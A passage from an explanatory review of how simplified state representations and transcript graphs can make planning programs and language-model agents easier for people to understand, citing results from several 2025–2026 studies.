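People therefore seem to notice what they come across as they imagine events, whether or not it affects the outcome. This might also explain the satellite answers. Anyone who follows the two-camera plan step by step will come across the extra calibration, but needs a separate calculation to see that it causes no delay.

*How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyses two of the maze datasets and adds an eye-tracking experiment. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too, including irrelevant ones. Averaging each obstacle's relevance with that of others within three squares improved predictions of awareness in all three datasets, though this effect varied considerably between people. Participants also solved mazes faster when their awareness departed further from the earlier model's predictions, so the "optimal"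 simplification is not necessarily the one a person works with best.

### Using a simplification that someone else made

A person planning a route through a maze can see the whole maze, so if an obstacle they ignored turns out to matter, they can look again and include it. Someone reading a program's explanation sees only the details the program kept. For example, if the explanation is that truck 2 is too heavy for the bridge, and it omits the roadworks on the detour, the user cannot discover them by rereading it.

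The reader may also have noticed something the program treats as irrelevant. If the satellite's operator suspects that calibration is causing the delay, an explanation that mentions only the cameras' different abilities won't dispel that suspicion. The program could instead calculate the convergence of each visible difference between the two plans and add that calibrating the extra camera adds no time. The explanation would be longer than the minimum, but it would correct a mistake that people are known to make.

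To do this for a particular user, a program would need to know what that person tends to overlook. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the model of Ho and colleagues to infer this from behaviour, for example by estimating from someone's driving how strongly they tend to ignore ice. Such estimates could help a method such as HELM choose between explanations.

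Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be satisfied with an explanation even if it resembles one a person would give, and they plan to test this. Satisfaction alone would be a poor measure, because the most satisfied group in the travel study by Sreedharan and colleagues was also the slowest. Researchers could run a better test by giving new readers either a participant's explanation or the program's, then asking which truck would be faster if the bridge closed completely. Readers who understand why the weight limit matters should be able to work out that truck 1 would lose its advantage.

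## Readable state for language-model agents

Unlike a maze or a truck delivery, a language-model agent doesn't come with a fixed list of features that a designer can keep or drop. The agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a large language model for the next action, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) sets out the usual convention, in which the model decides based on a state made up of the latest observation and the whole history of the interaction, so the ground state is the transcript so far.

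The transcript that serves as the agent's state grows at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, and a method that merges frequently visited states has nothing to merge. Transcripts are also too long for most people to read. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports an average of 35,664 lines across 3,973 runs by agents that repair software.

### A program that keeps the state up to date

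Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace the transcript with a compact state that a small program updates after every step:

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}).

Here s_t is the new state, s_{t−1} the previous one, o_t the latest observation and a_{t−1} the action that led to it. The state starts empty. After each update the agent discards the raw text, so the model chooses its next action from the task instruction and s_t alone. Two transcripts that produce the same s_t count as one abstract state.

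The program works from the previous state because computing s_t from the whole transcript would require keeping the transcript. It is ordinary Python code that always gives the same output for the same input. In *ABBEL* (2025), by contrast, the language model rewrites a short statement of its beliefs after every observation. Such notes may be easier to read than code, but nobody can check in advance what the model will write. Once the original text is gone, a mistake would also carry over into every later state, which is why Chittepu and colleagues allow no randomness in the update.

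The language model stays fixed throughout, and only φ changes. The search tries to

maximise J(φ) − λ × T(φ), subject to J(φ) ≥ (1 − ε) × J_full and T(φ) < T_start.

J(φ) is the agent's success rate with the compact state, and J_full is its success rate with the full transcript. T(φ) is the average number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in the model's input at each step, and T_start is that average for the program the search starts with. Chittepu and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so if the original agent succeeds 90% of the time, the new one must reach 81%. They set λ to 0.0005, so among programs that meet this condition, saving 200 tokens per step counts as much as raising the success rate by ten percentage points.

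The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of programs and builds new ones from the best.

1. Start with a simple program that just collects the history.
2. Pick one program to revise or two to combine, favouring those with high scores.
3. Have a language model compare the agent's runs on the compact state with its runs on the full transcript, and list what information was missing or unnecessary. Then have it write a new program.
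4. Run the agent with the new program on the training tasks.
5. If the program breaks either condition, compare and repair it up to three times. Add only the best version to the population.
6. After five or ten rounds, return the best program found.

GPT-5.6 Luna acted as the agent, compared the runs and wrote the programs. Ten searches found a new best program 26 times in total, and 16 of those improvements came only after at least one repair.

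The success condition is less strict than it looks, because the agent tries each training task only once per program. For a household task with 12 training examples, if the agent solves all 12 with the full transcript, a program must solve at least 11 to pass. A program whose true success rate is 85%, which is too low, would still pass about 44% of the time. A search that tests dozens of programs will probably accept some like this, so the results on new tasks are more reliable.

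### Three standards of sufficiency

A compact state is sufficient if it keeps enough information, but there are several ways to define "enough". Chittepu and colleagues compare three.

The strictest standard requires the agent to behave the same way with the compact state as with the full transcript. At each step, it compares the agent's action probabilities in the two cases using the total variation distance, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two cases have no possible action in common. The sum of the expected distances over all steps, B(φ), must not exceed a tolerance δ. The second standard requires only that the two success rates differ by at most δ. Under the third, the compact state may lower the success rate by at most δ but may raise it by any amount.

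The three quantities always satisfy

J_full − J(φ) ≤ |J_full − J(φ)| ≤ B(φ).

The first inequality holds because no number is larger than its absolute value. The second holds because a run either succeeds or fails, so if the compact state shifts 20% of the probability from one action to another at some step, that shift changes the chance of success by at most 20 points. Adding up these limits over all steps gives B(φ). Any program that meets a stricter standard therefore meets the looser ones, but not the other way round. In the invented example below, δ is 10 points and the agent has to find a key.

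| State | Tokens | Looks first in | Success | Same behaviour | Same success rate | No worse success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 500 | left drawer | 80% | – | – | – |
| Program A | 200 | left drawer | 80% | yes | yes | yes |
| Program B | 150 | right drawer | 80% | no | yes | yes |
| Program C | 90 | right drawer | 95% | no | no | yes |
| Program D | 40 | right drawer | 60% | no | no | no |

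The smallest state allowed is 200 tokens under the first standard, 150 under the second and 90 under the third. A looser standard never requires a larger state, because every program that was allowed before is still allowed.

Chittepu and colleagues use the third standard. It is looser than any of the rules for exact abstraction, since even the loosest of those requires merged states to have the same best action. Programs B and C both meet the third standard, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which drawer the agent opens first.

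### Shorter input, similar success

The researchers tested the method in two text-based simulators. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld and simple science experiments in ScienceWorld. The researchers searched for a separate program for each of ten task types, then tested the programs on a total of 254 new tasks. The success rates below are averages over three runs, and the token counts come from the main evaluation.

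| Task | Success, full transcript | Success, program | Tokens per step | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and place an object | 99% | 96% | 281 → 82 | −71% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 98% | 100% | 296 → 247 | −17% |
| Clean and place | 70% | 73% | 519 → 245 | −53% |
| Heat and place | 78% | 85% | 555 → 172 | −69% |
| Cool and place | 75% | 73% | 561 → 167 | −70% |
| Place two objects | 92% | 89% | 430 → 402 | −7% |
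| Lifespan | 86% | 92% | 260 → 136 | −48% |
| Forces | 64% | 69% | 394 → 412 | +5% |
| Classification | 44% | 46% | 395 → 169 | −57% |
| Genetics | 69% | 86% | 401 → 247 | −38% |

Across all tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with the programs (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). A large average loss is unlikely, but the results for single rows are much less certain. On Forces, which had only 12 test tasks, the program seemed to raise success from 42% to 75% in the first run. But that program keeps the last 40 steps, and no run lasts longer than that, so both versions of the agent had the same information. With the full transcript, the agent scored 42%, 92% and 58% in the three runs.

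The program for placing two objects also keeps the last 40 steps, but the task may not need that much memory. A person would probably note where the objects are and how many are in place, and a second search might find a program that does the same.

Which information the programs keep matters more than how much they cut. Chittepu and colleagues also gave the agent only its most recent steps, cut to about the same length as the compact state. The agent's success rate was 10 points lower than with the programs, and 25.5 points lower when it had to find and place an object.

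The compact state saves more tokens on longer tasks. In BabyAI, a grid world where a run can last 576 steps, the full transcript reached about 27,500 tokens, while the compact state stayed at around 250. Average input fell by 95%, and success rates did not differ statistically significantly over 50 test runs.

### Inside the object-finding program

The program for finding and placing an object has 278 lines and up to 11 fields. The main fields are the agent's location, the target object and its destination, what the agent is holding, the places it has searched, the places it has yet to search, and the current phase of the task.

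Most of the rules match set phrases in the simulator's text. When the agent reads "you arrive at", the program updates the agent's location. When the text lists what the agent sees in or on something, the program marks that place as searched. If the target is there and the agent's hands are empty, the program records the target's location, changes the phase to "pickup" and clears the list of places to search.

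Suppose the agent has to put a saltshaker in a cabinet and knows of two countertops and a drawer.

| After visiting | Searched | Still to search | Saltshaker | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countertop 1 (a knife) | countertop 1 | countertop 2, drawer 1 | unknown | search |
| Countertop 2 (the saltshaker) | countertops 1 and 2 | – | countertop 2 | pickup |

Anyone can read these rows, and an engineer can look for faults in the rules. For example, if a new version of the simulator described the contents of a drawer without the words "you see", the program might not mark the drawer as searched, and the agent might keep going back to it.

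The code is harder to read than the state. The eight programs that sort information into fields are 165 to 428 lines long, and much of that is pattern matching that only a programmer could follow. The other two are only 10 and 18 lines long, but they leave people with the most to read because the state they produce is a list of up to 40 steps.

Chittepu and colleagues hid one group of fields at a time to find out which ones the model needs. The program kept its full state and updated it as usual, but the model received a copy without that group. They also counted how often the model referred to each group in its written reasoning or its actions. The table gives these counts for the household tasks, while the changes in success cover every task type whose program has such fields.

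| Hidden fields | Share of the model's references | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the task | 2.4% | −36.1 points |
| Recent observations | 10.5% | −29.3 points |
| Places searched and still to search | 20.4% | −29.1 points |
| Objects and containers | 21.0% | −15.5 points |
| Last action and its result | 2.8% | −10.0 points |
| Objects held | 3.8% | −8.5 points |
| Current location | 16.3% | −5.2 points |
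| Target or goal | 22.8% | +0.5 points |

In its written reasoning, the model referred to its goal most often, but hiding the goal made no measurable difference because the task instruction already contains it. It referred least often to the progress fields, which mattered most. In the cleaning task, hiding the record of which objects were clean cut success from 73% to 4%, because the agent found the object and then kept cleaning it until it ran out of steps. How often the model mentioned a field was therefore a poor guide to the field's importance.

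### Remembering is not deciding

The program shows what the agent remembers but not how the language model decides what to do. In the example, after the agent visits countertop 1, the state lists two places still to search. The language model, not the program, determines which one the agent will try next.

A model's beliefs about its situation do not fully explain its choices either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked beliefs and preferred actions while models reasoned about moves in text-based grid worlds. The models' reported uncertainty fell as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in preferred action.

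When an agent runs on the compact state, the model receives no other record of earlier steps. An engineer who sees that the state omits a misleading message from step 3 therefore knows that the model can no longer read it. But using the program as a surrogate for the original agent would mislead the engineer, because that agent's transcript still contains the message.

The two agents may also behave differently. Chittepu and colleagues instructed the language model used in the search not to recommend copying the original agent's actions, and they measured success and input length rather than action agreement. An abstraction chosen this way can change the behaviour it was meant to clarify. How well it works can also depend on the model. When the researchers gave the household programs to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, average success fell by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points, but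 success on the lamp task dropped from 95% to 84%. They recommend repeating the search for each new model.

Chittepu and colleagues describe the programs as directly inspectable, but they report no test with human readers. So there is no evidence yet that reading the compact state helps people predict the agent better than reading the transcript does. A simple test would be to show people one or the other and ask them where the agent will look next.

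### Merging repeated runs into one graph

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and looks for decisions it faces more than once. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run an agent ten times on the same task and merge equivalent states from all ten runs. The result resembles a policy graph, but its edges stand for actions, and hand-written rules define which states are equivalent. For household tasks, two states match if the agent has the same observation, location, held object and available commands, and has already moved the same objects.

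In one task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Over ten runs it took 60 actions, which the method reduced to 11 states and 14 edges. In the first state, the agent looked around in five runs and went straight to countertop 1 in the other five. In all ten runs, it later reached countertop 2 and took the same actions from there. A reader can see that the agent varies in how it searches but not in what it does afterward, which would be hard to notice in ten separate transcripts.

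Ma and colleagues measure consistency at a state v as the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action there. Ten runs make 45 pairs. With a five–five split, 20 pairs agree, so the consistency S_v is 0.44. The score for the whole task is

S = Σ n_v × S_v / total number of actions in all runs,

where n_v is the number of runs that visited state v. A state that only one run visited gets a consistency of 0, since there is nothing to compare it with.

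This score helps predict whether the agent usually succeeds. The researchers tested it with three models in three environments, measuring the chance that a randomly chosen successful task scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. The average was 0.811, compared with 0.769 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.5 for guessing.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. In a simulated online shop, some tasks that failed in all ten runs had high consistency scores. If the merging rules for the household tasks ignored which objects the agent had moved, the kitchen before and after a delivery could be merged into one state, and a sensible change of action would look like indecision. Edge labels also need the right amount of detail. "Go to" made up 41% to 60% of the household actions, so a graph without destinations would hide many differences. Ma and colleagues did not test the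 graphs on readers.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (*Automata from Agent Traces*, 2026) merge states much more aggressively. They label each message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and treat all points with the same latest activity as one state. Across twelve collections of transcripts, this produced state machines with only 7 to 43 states. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the code, both searches become one state that can lead to either editing or running. The reader can no longer tell that the agent edited the code before running it.

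Such a map may also reveal little about the model. In a set of customer-service tasks, one machine built from the transcripts of four models could replay every run of each model. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and surrounding software shape these maps more than the model does. A company that compared two models by the shape of their maps could therefore miss important differences between them.

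*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the history. A language model first sorts actions and results into general categories, and a learning algorithm then merges points only if similar behaviour follows them. For an agent that tests computer security, 20 runs on one task produced a model with 57 states. Keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced it to 7, which is easy to read but leaves out every failure. For another task, merging loops instead reduced the model from 41 states to 7, but one merged group contained a step that was important for success, so a reader of the short version could miss it. User studies are still being planned.

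### Graphs that people have used

Other tools draw a diagram of a single run for the person who has to check it. In *Transect* (2026), a graph of an AI agent's research project showed that the agent kept switching between drafting and reviewing a paper. This gave the evaluators a specific question to test: whether their set-up encouraged the agent to polish the text.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the security-testing system of the same name, shows a tree of the directions that an agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with its reasons. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one long run with the tree and another with an ordinary chat window. They reported that the agent's decisions were clearer and the work was less demanding with the tree. These are opinions, though, and ratings were a poor guide to understanding in the study by Boggess and colleagues.

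Jyu and colleagues measured correct answers instead. Their tool merges repeated commands and colours each one by its purpose, such as finding a bug or checking a repair. This reduces the average transcript to a graph of about 35 nodes and 50 edges, and clicking a node opens the original text. Five people looked for runs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the graphs and 2 of 25 with a text viewer. The researchers acknowledge that everyone used the text viewer first and that the tasks may have favoured a visual display. People can also find a repeated command without understanding why the agent repeated it.

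*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. Its tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's actions as a flow chart with failures in red. Twenty people answered ten questions about what an agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. Each person used the chart for five questions and the plain log for the other five, and the researchers swapped the two sets between groups. With the chart, people answered 95% of the questions correctly in an average of 44 seconds, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the log.

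The red markings may account for part of this gain, since they point to the errors that some questions were about. The chart also does not merge anything across runs, so it cannot show whether the agent would make the same mistake again. All ten questions were about past actions, but someone deciding whether to let an agent continue also needs to predict what it will do next.
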